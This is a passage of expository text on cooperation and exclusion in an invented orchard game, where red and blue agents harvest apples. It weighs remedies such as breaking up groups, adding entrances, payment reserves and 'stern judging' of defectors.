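Groups that exclude outsiders may also be the only ones protecting the supply. In the invented orchard, each blue agent gets 50 apples under exclusion but only 30 if all six agents strip the trees. Breaking up the red group can therefore make harvests more equal but leave the blue agents worse off. The blue agents gain only if all six agents limit how much they pick.

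This risk applies especially to remedies that keep agents from recognising each other. Two guards that can't tell each other from intruders may fire on each other, or let in so many agents that neither has a reason to spare the trees. Constantly changing agents' partners also keeps them from developing the habits that make a familiar pair efficient. Adding entrances can have the same effect, because it exposes a careful harvester to neighbours who take whatever it leaves.

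Remedies that change the gain from exploitation can preserve more of this cooperation. A reserve of 1.5 units per agent removes the profit from guarding against the blue agents, but it doesn't stop red agents from recognising one another or sharing work. Stern judging lets agents refuse known defectors from either group. A comparable rule for the orchard would let the guards keep out agents that strip the trees but require them to admit those that don't. The guards would then have to judge each blue agent by how it harvests, which is harder to learn than firing at a colour.
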